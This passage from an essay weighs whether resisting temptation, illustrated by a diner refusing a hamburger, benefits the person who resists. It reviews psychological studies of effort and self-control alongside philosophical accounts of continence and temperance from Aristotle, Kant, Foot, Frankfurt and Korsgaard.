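That positive result is fragile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19, it comes from one of four groups, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Everyone who climbed had climbed the same 270 steps before hearing about the mug, so someone "looking back" on 45 steps was responding to a story about how she got the mug rather than to less effort.

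Marcowski and colleagues also model how the effect differs between people. They write the value of a reward *x* that takes effort *E* as

$$sv(x) = x\,\big[1 + \omega\,\delta_1 E^{\gamma_1} - (1-\omega)\,\delta_2 E^{\gamma_2}\big]$$

The first term containing *E* is the value that effort adds, and the second is the value it takes away. The weight ω determines how much each term counts. In each term, δ sets the size of the effect and γ sets how it changes as effort increases. In one illustration, every δ and γ is 2 and ω is 0.2. At half the maximum effort, the mug is worth 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 złoty. If ω is 0.8 instead, the same effort raises the mug's value to 19.5 złoty.

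Looking ahead, 41% of people valued the mug less and less as the number of steps went up, and 8% valued it more and more. Looking back, the figures were 25% and 16%. For everyone else, the value rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. The formula is so flexible that some of these changes of direction may be noise, but it correctly predicted over 70% of the choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

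If refusing a hamburger works the same way, a diner could give opposite answers when asked about it in the morning and after lunch. In the morning, she can still avoid the effort, so its burden matters to her decision. After lunch, she knows what the effort was like, but she may also want to believe it was worthwhile. Neither answer is clearly the better measure of her welfare.

### More meaning, less pleasure

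Effort might also make an activity more meaningful without making it more pleasant. Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025) investigated this in *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning*. Inzlicht told Hidden Brain about the kind of task involved. One group saw four-digit numbers and added 3 to each digit, while another added 0, so they only had to remember and repeat the number. Neither task had any purpose, but people who added 3 rated theirs as more important and meaningful, and in some cases felt they were learning or mastering something.

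The researchers also asked people about 40 to 50 everyday activities, such as doing taxes, exercising and going to parties. People said they got less pleasure but more meaning from the activities that took more effort. This comparison can't show that the effort created the meaning, since caring for a sick child is both more effortful and more important than taking a bath. The number task is better evidence because the sums were not important in themselves.

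*Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in leisure, where people have more freedom to choose what they do. Across five studies, 2,569 people rated effortful activities as more meaningful but less enjoyable. However, *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, by Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht, describes preliminary findings that harder tasks bring more meaning only up to a point.

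For a hedonist, meaning counts only if it improves someone's experience, perhaps later, when she remembers the day with satisfaction. An objective-list theorist could count it separately, but would probably want the activity to *be* meaningful. Adding 3 to each digit of a number is pointless, however meaningful it feels. Someone who values the diner's refusal because the diner finds it meaningful therefore needs to say whether the feeling is enough, or whether it must respond to something that really matters.

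The feeling might also come from something other than the effort. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, consider three ways to resolve the paradox:

- People may mistake their feelings about an outcome for feelings about the effort.
- They may seek effort only because it brings larger rewards.
- Both liking and disliking effort may be useful, because together they stop people from doing too little or too much.

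If the first explanation is right, the diner may mistake her pleasure at having eaten well for satisfaction with the struggle, so a score could count the same pleasure twice. On the second, effort has only instrumental value. The third explains why people might have both attitudes, but a useful attitude isn't necessarily an accurate guide to what is good for them.

### Difficulty and achievement

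The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), argues that difficulty makes achievements valuable, regardless of how it feels. The value of the result often can't explain why an achievement matters. Standing on a summit, for example, is of little use to a climber, who could enjoy the same view from a helicopter. On Bradford's perfectionist account, exercising characteristic human capacities, including the will, is good in itself, and difficult tasks exercise the will intensely.

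In the lunch example, this argument supports the strong form of the view that resistance is valuable. Refusing the hamburger exercises the diner's will, and an easier refusal would have exercised it less. The argument doesn't depend on her liking the vegetarian dish more afterwards or finding the struggle meaningful. But it implies that if two women refuse the same hamburger, the one who finds it harder achieves more.

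Needless difficulty is a problem for any view of this kind. The diner could make her walk to the restaurant harder by putting stones in her shoes, but few people would think this improved her lunch hour. A perfectionist can reply that reason is a characteristic human capacity too. Someone who makes a task harder for no purpose exercises her will but reasons badly, so she may gain nothing overall.

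This reply shouldn't rule out the value of effort in mountaineering, even though a climber who could take a cable car also chooses the hard way. She wants to climb the mountain, which she can't do by riding to the top. The diner wants a healthy lunch, which she can get just as well in a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. The difficulty of resisting a hamburger therefore seems needless unless she has made refusing temptation part of her goal.

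Some difficulty that looks needless is useful. *Against frictionless AI* cites research in which struggling to recall and reorganize information improved understanding and memory. But that is a reason to value the struggle for its effects, and it would apply to the lunch only if refusing the hamburger taught the diner something comparable.

People's choices also suggest that they dislike needless effort. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people donate more to a charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic, a finding known as the martyrdom effect. But they are less likely to join an effortful fundraiser when there is an obvious effortless way to raise money for the same cause. This could explain why a diner might always book a vegetarian restaurant, yet be glad to have refused a hamburger when a colleague books somewhere else. When she does the booking, she can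 see an easier way to get a meatless lunch, whereas at the colleague's restaurant she can get one only by resisting the hamburger.

### From doing something hard to refraining

Most of this evidence concerns effort spent doing something, such as adding numbers, climbing steps or building furniture, whereas the diner's effort goes into not doing something. Inzlicht and colleagues include sticking to an unpleasant diet among their examples of effort, but their review gives more evidence about working for a reward than about turning one down.

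In one experiment, people gave more money to a shared fund when giving required them to keep their hands in ice water than when it was painless. This resembles resisting temptation, because they had to resist the urge to pull their hands out. However, they were deciding how much to give, and the pain was for a cause that helped others. Their generosity doesn't show that enduring the pain was good for them, or that they would have valued it if only their own diet had been at stake.

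Inzlicht and colleagues also suspect that the martyrdom effect depends mainly on whether there is any effort at all, since lengthening a charity run doesn't seem to matter much. If resistance worked this way, refusing an extremely tempting hamburger would be worth about as much as refusing a slightly tempting one, even though it would be far more of a strain. This fits the idea that the value of resisting grows quickly at first and then levels off as the strain increases.

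These mechanisms may not carry over easily to resisting temptation. Building a bookshelf produces something the builder can grow fond of, whereas the diner could have eaten the same dish without a struggle. Justifying the effort to herself might make her like the dish more, or make her more committed to eating well. Contrast could make the dish taste better after ten uncomfortable minutes, or worse because she can still smell the hamburger.

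Effort becomes rewarding through learned industriousness only if it leads to rewards fairly reliably. Someone who resists temptation gives up an immediate reward, and any benefit to their health may take years to appear. Willpower also often fails. Inzlicht has found that people succeed about half the time when they report deliberately using willpower, compared with about a third of the time when they don't. Effort that works this unreliably is unlikely to become rewarding unless something else, such as praise, quickly follows success.

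*Training Willpower* nevertheless applies Eisenberger's theory to self-control, and proposes that long practice at effortful control increases the benefit people expect from activities that require it. An experiment in *Breaking Procrastination Down* offers some support for part of this idea. People who received feedback as they completed parts of a task they had been putting off found their effort more rewarding, although they didn't report trying harder. Working on such a task usually means resisting something more enjoyable, but the feedback may have made progress on the task more satisfying, rather than resistance itself.

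None of these experiments varied how hard it was to refrain while keeping the result the same. They make it plausible that effort could add value to resisting, but we can't infer from them how much value, if any, to add to the lunch.

Toussaert's gossip experiment could be adapted to test whether people value the effort of resisting temptation. Researchers could give some people a dull story and others a gripping one, and ask them all to leave it unread during a task easy enough that the story wouldn't affect their performance. Participants would then rate how pleasant and meaningful the session was, and say whether they would choose to face the same temptation again. If the temptation were too strong, many people would give in, and those who held out might be the ones who found it easiest. A large bonus for resisting would keep people from giving in, as it did for Raio and Glimcher's dieters,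 but it would also give them an outside reason for their effort and could remove the justification effect. If the gripping story made resisting less pleasant but more meaningful, refraining would resemble adding 3 to each digit. If it only made the session less pleasant, that would suggest that people value effort only when it accomplishes more than a refusal.

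## How do people feel after resisting a temptation?

People usually resist temptation when no researcher is around, so psychologists have asked them about temptations in their daily lives, often through a method called experience sampling. Participants carry a phone or similar device that prompts them at random times to answer a few questions about what they are doing and feeling. They don't have to remember much, and the random timing picks up dull moments as well as the ones they would choose to talk about.

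### A week of everyday desires

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave handheld devices to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany. Their average age was about 25, and nearly three-quarters were students. Seven times a day for a week, participants used the device to report whether they felt a desire or had felt one in the past half-hour. If so, they reported what they wanted and how strongly, whether they had tried to resist, and whether they had acted on the desire. They also rated how much it conflicted with their other goals, from 0 (no conflict) to 4 (very high).

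Over the week, participants reported 7,827 desires. The most common were for food (28%), and a typical desire had lasted 16 to 20 minutes. About 53% of the desires didn't conflict with any goal, 27% conflicted mildly or somewhat, and 20% conflicted more seriously. People tried to resist 42% of their desires and acted on 48%.

People acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist, but on only 17% of those they did. Even when people tried to resist a desire they had rated "irresistible", they gave in only about a quarter of the time. These figures probably overstate how well willpower worked. People also didn't act on 30% of the desires they weren't resisting, presumably for lack of opportunity, and some who resisted may have given in soon after they answered.

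Strong desires caused no more conflict than weak ones, but people reported more conflict when the goal at risk was more important to them. If the diner's strain depends on how much conflict she feels, then the self-control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't measure her strain, because that cost doesn't depend on how important her goal is. However, Hofmann and colleagues set the importance of the goal to zero whenever someone reported no conflict, which alone would have produced part of the link between importance and conflict.

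### Happiness during a temptation

A 2013 analysis of the same data compared how happy people were when they had acted on a desire and when they hadn't. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs* (Hofmann, Diel and Seibel, 2018) describes the possible results for temptations. A person might enjoy a hamburger just as much when she thinks she shouldn't eat it, or more because it is forbidden. Guilt might also reduce her enjoyment, even to the point where she ends up less happy than if she had refused.

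The results suggest that giving in to temptation is pleasant, but much less so than satisfying a harmless desire. People who had acted on an untempting desire were happier than people who hadn't by 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how much the reports vary). For tempting desires, the difference was only 0.13. If happiness follows a bell curve, someone who has acted on an untempting desire will be happier than someone who hasn't about 74% of the time. For a tempting desire, the figure is about 54%, where 50% would mean no difference. In the main analysis, which covered only desires people felt at that moment, the gain from giving in to temptation could have been due to chance.

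Guilt, pride and regret could statistically explain why the gain was smaller, because there was no longer a reliable difference between tempting and untempting desires after adjusting for these emotions. But people reported their emotions and happiness in the same questionnaire, so unhappiness may also have made them more inclined to feel guilty.

The small gain could mean that giving in made people feel guilty, that resisting made them feel proud, or both. Comparing people who hadn't acted on their desires is a better way to learn about resisting. Those with a tempting desire were considerably less happy than those with an untempting one. Both groups lacked something they wanted, so the conflict is a plausible reason for the difference, and any pride in resisting was too small to make up for it. While the diner is refusing the hamburger, she probably feels worse than if she were just waiting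 for a coffee, but hardly worse than if she had given in.

The regret scores complicate this picture:

| Type of desire | Average regret after acting on it | Average regret after not acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Untempting | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Tempting | 0.87 | 0.96 |

People regretted resisting a temptation about as much as giving in to one. But they also felt considerable regret when they didn't act on an untempting desire, so most of the regret after resisting could come from missing out on something pleasant, a loss that commitment utility already includes. Regret was only 0.2 higher when the desire was a temptation. That difference seems to come from the temptation itself, but it may be due to chance.

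These data also measure how people feel during a temptation more than how they feel afterwards. In the main analysis, everyone who hadn't acted was still feeling the desire. Some of them weren't resisting either, since someone who wanted a hamburger but couldn't get one would count as not having acted. Temptations may also arise in less happy circumstances. Conflict was highest at work, where people wanted to sleep or relax and couldn't, so being at work may have affected their mood more than resisting did.

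### Regret after a healthy choice

According to *How Anticipated Emotions Guide Self-Control Judgments*, people associate resisting temptation with pride, because they have kept to their goal, and with frustration, because they still want what they refused. They associate giving in with pleasure, because they get what they wanted, and with guilt, because they have failed to keep to their goal. These emotions depend on what a person chose, so two diners who refuse the same hamburger might feel equally proud and frustrated even if only one of them struggled.

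Becker, Jostmann and colleagues (2019), in *Spoiling the Pleasure of Success*, tested whether the struggle itself affects how people feel. They ran five studies of food choices, using imagined scenarios, choices in everyday settings and experience sampling. They measured conflict indirectly in the first two studies, by asking people how difficult it was to choose, and directly in the third and fifth.

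The more difficulty or conflict people experienced, the worse they felt about their choice afterwards, whether it was healthy or unhealthy. More conflict went with more guilt and regret, less satisfaction, and lower odds of making a similar choice in future.

If the conflict caused these feelings, the diner's struggle makes her lunch worse even after she has ordered, and a score that only counts her discomfort while she is deciding would leave this out. But conflict may also be a sign that she is unsure what is best. Any close decision can leave a person wondering about the other option. Someone who isn't convinced the vegetarian dish is better will find it harder to choose and be less satisfied with her choice, even if the struggle has no effect on how she feels.

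The lower odds of choosing the same way again don't support the idea that resisting is valuable as practice. They could reflect one of Fennell's erosion costs, but people who find healthy choices hard are probably less likely to make them anyway.

In her doctoral thesis, *Self-control conflict in the eating domain* (2017), Becker reports that pride after a healthy choice didn't generally increase with conflict. The last two studies suggest that more conflict can lead to more pride, but only when people are first reminded that their choice was a successful act of self-control.

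This makes it hard to estimate *k*, the worth of resisting. The diner may feel no prouder of a hard refusal than of an easy one until a colleague tells her how well she did. For a hedonist, the pride counts wherever it comes from, so the colleague has made her better off. But a researcher who asks her how it felt to resist temptation may also cause some of the pride she reports.

### What people remember feeling

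In *The Experience of Succeeding and Failing at Self-Control*, Andrade and Hoyle (2022) analyzed responses from 132 people in the United States, who each recalled four episodes of temptation from the previous two weeks and described them in their own words. In two, they had tried to stop themselves from doing something, once successfully and once not. In the other two, they had tried to make themselves do something, again with one success and one failure. Andrade then classified the emotions people said they felt after each decision.

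| Episode | Positive emotions, as a share of all emotions mentioned | Common emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Held back successfully | 55% | Relief (16%) |
| Failed to hold back | 28% | Happiness (18%), guilt (16%), regret (15%), anger (14%) |
| Successfully made themselves act | 60% | Happiness (about 32%), relief (about 14%) |
| Failed to make themselves act | 23% | Guilt (26%), anger (13%), regret (9%) |

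People felt better after resisting a temptation than after giving in, but nearly half the emotions they mentioned after resisting were negative. Someone who didn't buy a television felt "oddly relieved" but also disappointed. Another person was proud of not eating a meal but had really longed for it. A third was relieved not to have hit a friend but felt guilty about having had the impulse. Guilt of this kind may help explain why people can feel guilty after a healthy choice.

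Andrade and Hoyle describe some successes as resembling "unresolved temptations". Eating chocolate brings an immediate reward, but someone who sticks to her diet may see no benefit that day. People who gave in often felt good at first and then guilty or disappointed in themselves.

People were relieved that they hadn't bought an expensive purse, started a fight or risked a car accident by drinking. They felt better because they had avoided something worse, which doesn't by itself show that being tempted benefited them. A diner at a vegetarian restaurant doesn't feel the relief of having resisted a hamburger, but she also has no reason to worry that she will give in. To find out whether being tempted by a hamburger improved another diner's lunch, one would have to subtract that diner's worry from her relief.

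People's own idea of successful self-control sometimes differed from what an outside observer would call good behaviour. One person on parole didn't want to smoke marijuana in case of a drug test, but did so to celebrate with friends and counted it as a success. Another had planned to forget about dieting and eat seconds, thirds and dessert, but failed and watched their calories instead. A study that counts the healthier option as a success for everyone would misclassify the second person, and might then report that self-control had left them disappointed.

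People may also have misremembered how they felt. Andrade and Hoyle note that younger adults recall negative emotional events better than neutral ones but don't show the same advantage for positive events. This could make successful resistance seem gloomier in memory than it was. Andrade and Hoyle also used a single question to ask about emotions during and after the decision, so it wasn't always clear whether someone was describing the struggle or its aftermath.

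### Why are people with strong self-control happier?

Trait self-control is a person's general tendency to act on long-term goals, and psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire. Hofmann and colleagues reviewed the research and found that people who score high on it report being more satisfied with their lives. They discuss work by Wiese and colleagues, who found no point, across several studies and measures, beyond which more self-control goes with lower well-being.

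Resisting temptation is often frustrating, and giving in can improve a person's mood for a while. Wenzel and colleagues (2024) found that inhibiting desires and managing one's emotions to feel good are, on average, somewhat incompatible. The happiness of people with strong self-control would therefore be surprising if they spent their days suppressing urges.

The Würzburg study suggests an answer, because people with strong self-control resisted temptation less often than others. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above average in trait self-control.

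| Measure | Low trait self-control | High trait self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of desires (0 to 7) | 4.20 | 3.88 |
| Conflict with other goals (0 to 4) | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Chance of trying to resist, for the same amount of conflict | 42% | 35% |

When people with strong self-control tried to resist a temptation, they weren't reliably more successful than anyone else. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that such people mostly avoid temptations in the first place. For example, a diner with strong self-control might always eat at the vegetarian restaurant and no longer think about other restaurants.

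People with strong self-control might instead have the same desires as everyone else but not see them as a problem. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 other people how problematic each kind of desire would be for the average person. Participants with strong self-control had less problematic desires by these ratings too, although the correlation was weak (−0.20).

People with high self-control may also resolve conflict so quickly that they hardly notice it. *Trait self-control and healthy/unhealthy food choices* (2015) reports a study of 115 students who used a computer mouse to sort pictures of food into positive and negative categories. Their mouse movements showed signs of conflict whether their self-control was high or low, but those with high self-control resolved it faster. In everyday life, a conflict that ends in a fraction of a second probably involves little strain, and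 a person might truthfully report feeling none.

People with strong self-control also don't seem to refuse every pleasure. In the Würzburg study, they acted on their desires about as often as other people did. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) combined several daily-life datasets and found that people with strong self-control had fewer conflicts and were more selective about when they indulged. Both were associated with feeling better. Such a person might enjoy a hamburger at a friend's birthday lunch and not want one on an ordinary working day. The pattern doesn't show whether she plans it that way or her desires happen to fit her goals.

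The title of Bernecker, Becker and Guobyte (2025), *High Self-Control Individuals Prefer Meaning over Pleasure*, offers another explanation. People who care less about pleasure give up less when they refuse something pleasant, so they may find refusing easier without being any better at resisting desire.

How often people resist temptation can be a misleading measure of their self-control. In the Würzburg study, people high in perfectionism tried to resist 43% of the time, compared with 34% for people low in it, but they also had stronger desires and more conflict. Counting attempts would rank them above people who had arranged their lives so that they rarely needed to resist.

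### What a correlation can't say about one lunch

Even if everyone with strong self-control were happier than everyone without it, a single act of resistance could still be good, bad or neutral for the person resisting. Suppose one woman plans her lunches, so she has to refuse a hamburger only once a week, while another has to do so six times. The table compares two possibilities, with invented numbers for the effects on their welfare over the week.

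| Effect of each refusal | Other benefits of planning | Woman who plans | Woman who doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | 2.5 |
| +0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

In the first case, the woman who plans is better off because she has fewer unpleasant struggles. In the second, every struggle does some good, and she is better off because planning also improves her health and finances. A researcher who compared only their trait self-control and their well-being would see the same difference in both cases.

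The relationship could also run the other way. Someone who is happy and well rested may find it easier to stick to her plans, and someone with plenty of money has fewer reasons to feel conflicted about buying lunch. People often rate both their own self-control and their own well-being, so someone who thinks well of herself may report both strong self-control and a good life.

Following the same person over time would remove some of these problems, since personality and income change little from day to day. But people don't face temptations at random. Some pay to avoid them, and others face them and give in. Studies that ask people how they felt after resisting may therefore cover mostly the easier cases, which would make resisting seem less unpleasant than it would be for someone who couldn't avoid the temptation.

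### When to ask, and what to compare

The answer also depends on when researchers ask. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that people increasingly regret choosing virtue over pleasure as time passes. (Hyperopia is long-sightedness, here meaning excessive concern with the future.) Someone who goes to a party instead of working may feel guilty right afterward, but the guilt fades with the years. A person who stayed in to work may still feel years later that she missed out, and each further evening of work may add to that feeling.

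Years later, people are less likely to regret refusing a hamburger than missing a party or a holiday. A person may also appreciate the benefits of resisting only after a long time, for instance when a medical check-up goes well. A hedonist would count the person's feelings at every moment, while someone who cares about what people endorse on reflection would give more weight to a calm judgement made later. But by then the person may have forgotten what the craving was like.

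The most useful comparison for the dispute about strain would be between two lunches with the same vegetarian dish, one with a craving for a hamburger and one without. Becker and colleagues come closest, because they can compare healthy choices that involved more conflict with those that involved less. But someone who orders vegetables without conflict may like them more, and that alone would make her enjoy her lunch more.

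The Würzburg study compared people who hadn't acted on a tempting desire with people who hadn't acted on an untempting one. It couldn't compare either group with people who wanted nothing, because the questionnaire ended as soon as someone reported having no desire. A participant who felt content after a vegetarian lunch, for example, would not have reported how happy she was.

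## Is it better to overcome temptation or to feel none?

Two women at a restaurant order the vegetarian dish instead of a hamburger. One badly wants the hamburger, and the other doesn't want it. In Aristotle's terms, the first woman is continent and the second is temperate. He thought it was better to be temperate, but many people feel the continent woman has done something more impressive.

### Continence and temperance

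In a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, Aristotle writes that neither the continent nor the temperate person ever acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure. The continent person would enjoy the wrong thing but doesn't let this sway her, while the temperate person wouldn't enjoy it.

Someone who holds out against temptation is continent only if she is holding to a right purpose. Aristotle calls people obstinate if they stick to a resolution whatever anyone tells them. He thinks they resemble people who give in to temptation, since they too are following a pleasure, that of winning an argument. If the diner's doctor told her to eat more red meat and she refused the hamburger out of stubbornness, she wouldn't be continent. A lack of craving isn't always a good sign either. Aristotle says a few people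 take too little delight in bodily pleasures, and he counts this as a fault.

*The continence of virtue* sets out his reasons for ranking temperance higher. He counts continence as good and praiseworthy. But he thinks a virtuous person, whose appetite and reason "speak with the same voice", has a finer character as well as a more comfortable one. On his view, the diner's craving is an imperfection even when she resists it.

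A temperate woman has no temptation to overcome, so it can seem odd to give her more credit than a woman who has to resist it. Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, answers that her temperance may once have been hard to acquire, just as an athlete who seems to clear hurdles effortlessly has trained for years. She may also be someone who would resist a craving if she had one. The *Magna Moralia*, which Aristotle may not have written, calls the temperate person continent in this sense. Two women who feel no craving can therefore differ in character, if only one of them would resist a craving when it came.

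Long doesn't think all the value of temperance comes from past or hypothetical struggles, though. He imagines having a constant, powerful urge to kidnap people and torture them to death, and never acting on it. He would be overcoming far more temptation than most people ever feel. If overcoming temptation were what made someone good, his friends should think better of him when they found out about the urge. They would more likely be horrified, even if they gave him credit for his restraint.

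A craving for a hamburger is much less alarming, and Long agrees that people who admire resistance usually have ordinary temptations in mind. But his example shows that we can't judge how good someone is only by how much temptation they overcome.

*The continence of virtue* argues that the two states differ only in degree. It holds that virtue is continence matured by practice, and that nobody becomes so virtuous that they can do without continence. In the paper's example, two neighbours, Jim and Jack, are in bed on a Sunday morning when each remembers that he promised to drive his mother to visit someone in hospital. Both would rather stay in bed, but both get up. Jim is content to have done what he should. Jack also wants to become someone who does such things gladly, and he treats getting up as practice. Jack's effort has a value that Jim's lacks, but part of that value is that it should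 leave him with less temptation to overcome.

### Kant on duty and inclination

People often attribute the opposite ranking to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man who has always enjoyed helping others until his own sorrows extinguish his sympathy. The man still makes himself help, purely because it is his duty, and Kant says his action has genuine moral worth only then. A reader could easily conclude that an action has no moral worth unless the person doing it would rather do something else.

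Long argues that this is a misreading. For Kant, an action has moral worth when someone does it from duty, that is, because it is right. It is hard to tell whether duty or enjoyment moved her if she would also enjoy the action, and much easier if she would hate it. A contrary desire is therefore useful evidence about her motive, but the action can have moral worth without it. Kant even thinks that people have a duty to cultivate pleasure in doing what duty requires. *Complex Harmony* (Schuster 2020) points out that although Kant often describes virtue as self-control, he also associates it with an inner freedom from competing motives.

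The same reasoning applies to lunch. A friend who sees the diner order the vegetarian dish can't tell whether she is committed to eating well or just likes lentils. If she is gazing at someone else's hamburger, her commitment is easier to see. But she could have been just as committed on a day when she had no craving. (Kant wouldn't normally find moral worth in a person's efforts to protect her own health for the sake of her own happiness, so this borrows only his point about evidence.)

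### Where the difficulty comes from

In *Virtues and Vices* (1978), the philosopher Philippa Foot asks who shows more courage, someone who wants to run away but doesn't, or someone who doesn't want to. She thinks the question is puzzling because people treat all difficulties alike. In a passage that Schuster quotes, she says that some difficulties "provide an occasion for much virtue", while others show "that virtue is incomplete". A poor man who could easily steal without getting caught shows more virtue by being honest, because his circumstances make honesty difficult. If he has to fight a desire to steal, the difficulty comes from his own character and shows that he isn't fully honest.

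Suppose the diner missed breakfast because her train was late, and her colleagues have ordered a plate of small hamburgers for the table. On Foot's account, she shows more temperance by calmly eating her vegetables than she would on an ordinary day. But if she has eaten well and is sitting alone, and still has to fight the urge to order a hamburger, the fight shows that she isn't fully temperate. So an observer who knows only how much strain she felt can't tell how virtuous she was. Difficulty caused by her circumstances is also hard to separate in practice from difficulty caused by her character, because a missed breakfast makes lunch harder by increasing her appetite.

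Schuster objects that Foot doesn't fully answer her own question. The poor man she admires is in a tempting situation but isn't tempted, so we still don't know whether *finding* it hard to act well can ever be to someone's credit. Schuster thinks it can. In one of his examples, Veronica has to judge an art competition that her daughter has entered. The daughter struggles with her self-esteem, and her work isn't good enough for a prize. Veronica is never tempted to cheat and judges fairly, but it hurts her to do so.

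Schuster calls this evaluative conflict, because Veronica values two things and can't protect both. Connie, in the same position, is tempted to cheat but resists. She has motivational conflict, because she feels moved towards two incompatible actions. Schuster argues that Veronica can be fully virtuous but Connie is only continent. Consuela, a third mother, shuts out all concern for her daughter while judging and feels no conflict. Schuster thinks she finds it *too* easy, so a lack of conflict can also be a flaw.

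Evaluative conflict sometimes reflects a lack of virtue. Connor isn't moved to have an affair, but he finds it hard to be a wholehearted partner because he would value the thrill of one. Conrad keeps his promise to go with a friend to her father's wake, but he keeps thinking about the baseball game he is missing. Both are less than virtuous because of what they care about or when they care about it.

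Schuster extends this to temperance, although Aristotle thought that temperance ruled out any conflict. Physical pleasures have a place in a good life, so a temperate diner may regret missing a hamburger as long as she isn't drawn to order it. But resisting temptation, by definition, involves being drawn to the other option. Schuster's argument therefore shows that some discomfort in choosing well is compatible with virtue, but not that overcoming temptation is more virtuous than feeling none.

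Long is more accepting of temptation. He thinks a brave person should feel some temptation to avoid a burning building even when she has to enter it, because burning is bad and her emotions should reflect that. Likewise, someone whose job is to tell families that a soldier has died ought to feel reluctant, and we would think badly of anyone who enjoyed it. But he accepts these temptations because they correctly represent something bad about the situation, not because they make the right action harder. Missing a hamburger is a small loss, so on his account it would justify a small pang, not ten minutes of misery.

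A woman who knows she would crave a hamburger might book a vegetarian restaurant. Haug argues in *Resolving Two Tensions in (Neo-)Aristotelian Approaches to Self-control* that the traditional scheme has trouble classifying people like her. She isn't continent in the usual sense, because she has no contrary desire to resist at lunch, but she isn't temperate either, because she would have one if she went elsewhere. Yet philosophers and psychologists usually count avoiding temptation as self-control. If they are right, Haug argues, trait self-control can't be the same as continence. Evidence that people with strong trait self-control are happier therefore doesn't show that continent people are.

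### Wholeheartedness and self-constitution

Two modern accounts of agency seem to disagree about whether inner conflict is a defect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict has taken a side in his own conflict, because he wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act.

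In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the first, desires compete for priority. A diner who wants both soup and a hamburger can choose the soup, and have the hamburger if the soup has run out. In the second, she has to decide whether a desire deserves any place in her ranking. If she rejects her craving for the hamburger outright, she treats it as something to keep out of her decision, so the hamburger isn't her second choice.

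Frankfurt thinks a divided will is a defect, because a person who is on both sides of a conflict will oppose herself whatever she does. But a craving doesn't by itself divide her will. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he says that someone can be wholehearted and still be troubled by inner opposition, as long as she is fully resolved about which side she is on. A diner who longs for a hamburger but has no doubt about refusing it is wholehearted, while a diner with only a mild craving isn't if she can't settle whether she wants to give up meat. Frankfurt's theory therefore doesn't count the continent woman's strain as a defect of agency, but it doesn't give her credit for the strain either.

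Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), treats unity as something a person has to keep achieving. A person has many impulses, and if one of them simply makes her move, it is hard to say that *she* has acted. To act, she has to decide as a whole person, on principles she can accept as her own. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution, because by deciding this way she makes herself a single agent.

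Korsgaard contrasts two models of inner conflict. In one, reason and appetite fight, and the stronger side determines what the person does. She objects that this leaves no role for the person. In the other, which she takes from Plato, the soul is like a city with a constitution. Appetite can make a proposal, but reason has the authority to accept or reject it. When the diner notices that she wants a hamburger, considers the idea and turns it down, she is exercising agency.

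A stronger craving doesn't in itself make the work greater, so this isn't an argument for the worth of resisting. The diner also decides as a whole person when she considers the vegetarian dish and accepts it, or when she picks a restaurant that morning. Korsgaard rejects both the idea that a good person is like a well-trained dog, cheerfully doing whatever it should, and the idea that a good person is a sinner who must keep beating down wicked desires. According to *The continence of virtue*, she also thinks the passions don't need to be weak, but should be directed towards the same objects as a person's rational principles.

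Korsgaard gives the diner a reason to want to make her own decisions instead of being carried along by an impulse or managed by someone else. That is a reason to value the ability to resist temptation, but not to prefer a lunch at which she has to use it.

### Admirable, but good for her?

Resisting temptation may be bad for the person who does it, even if it is admirable. Aristotle's discussion of courage, which Schuster quotes, gives a clear example: the more virtuous and happy a man is, the more it will pain him to face death, because he has more to lose. This makes him no less brave, and probably braver. But his bravery doesn't reduce his loss, and if anything we admire him more because he loses so much.

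Long also cites Aristotle's view that it would be wicked to seek war in order to have an occasion for courage. Courage is good, but it needs danger, which is bad. Long adds that it would also be wicked to hope that one's neighbours suffer misfortunes so that one can be generous to them. Resisting temptation may be similar. Once the diner has a craving, she does well to resist it, but she has no reason to wish for one. We could then admire her for refusing the hamburger and still think she would have had a better lunch without the craving.

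So praise alone doesn't make up for the strain. Counting resistance to temptation as a benefit to the person who resists, and not just as a success of her agency in Sen's sense, requires a further premise. Perfectionists have one if they hold that exercising her reason and will is good for her whether or not she enjoys it.

This premise supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose that acting on her considered judgement is worth 4 to the diner, and that the strain of self-control really is a loss of 3 to her.

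| Lunch | Worth without the premise | Value of acting on her judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian restaurant, which she chose | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Both on the menu, and she resists | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Both on the menu, and she gives in | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Resisting is now 7 better than giving in, instead of 3. But it is still 3 worse than eating the same dish without temptation, because she also acted on her judgement when she chose the vegetarian restaurant. To close that gap, a perfectionist has to claim that acting on reason *against opposition* is worth at least 3 more than acting on it unopposed. Bradford's argument about difficult achievements gives one reason to accept this claim. But Aristotle, who inspired much of the perfectionist tradition, ranked acting well without opposition above acting well against it.

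Other philosophers reject the premise. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), argues that being an excellent example of one's kind is different from having a life that goes well for oneself. Even Thomas Hurka, one of the best-known defenders of perfectionism, presents it in *Perfectionism* (1993) as an account of a good human life, not a theory of well-being.

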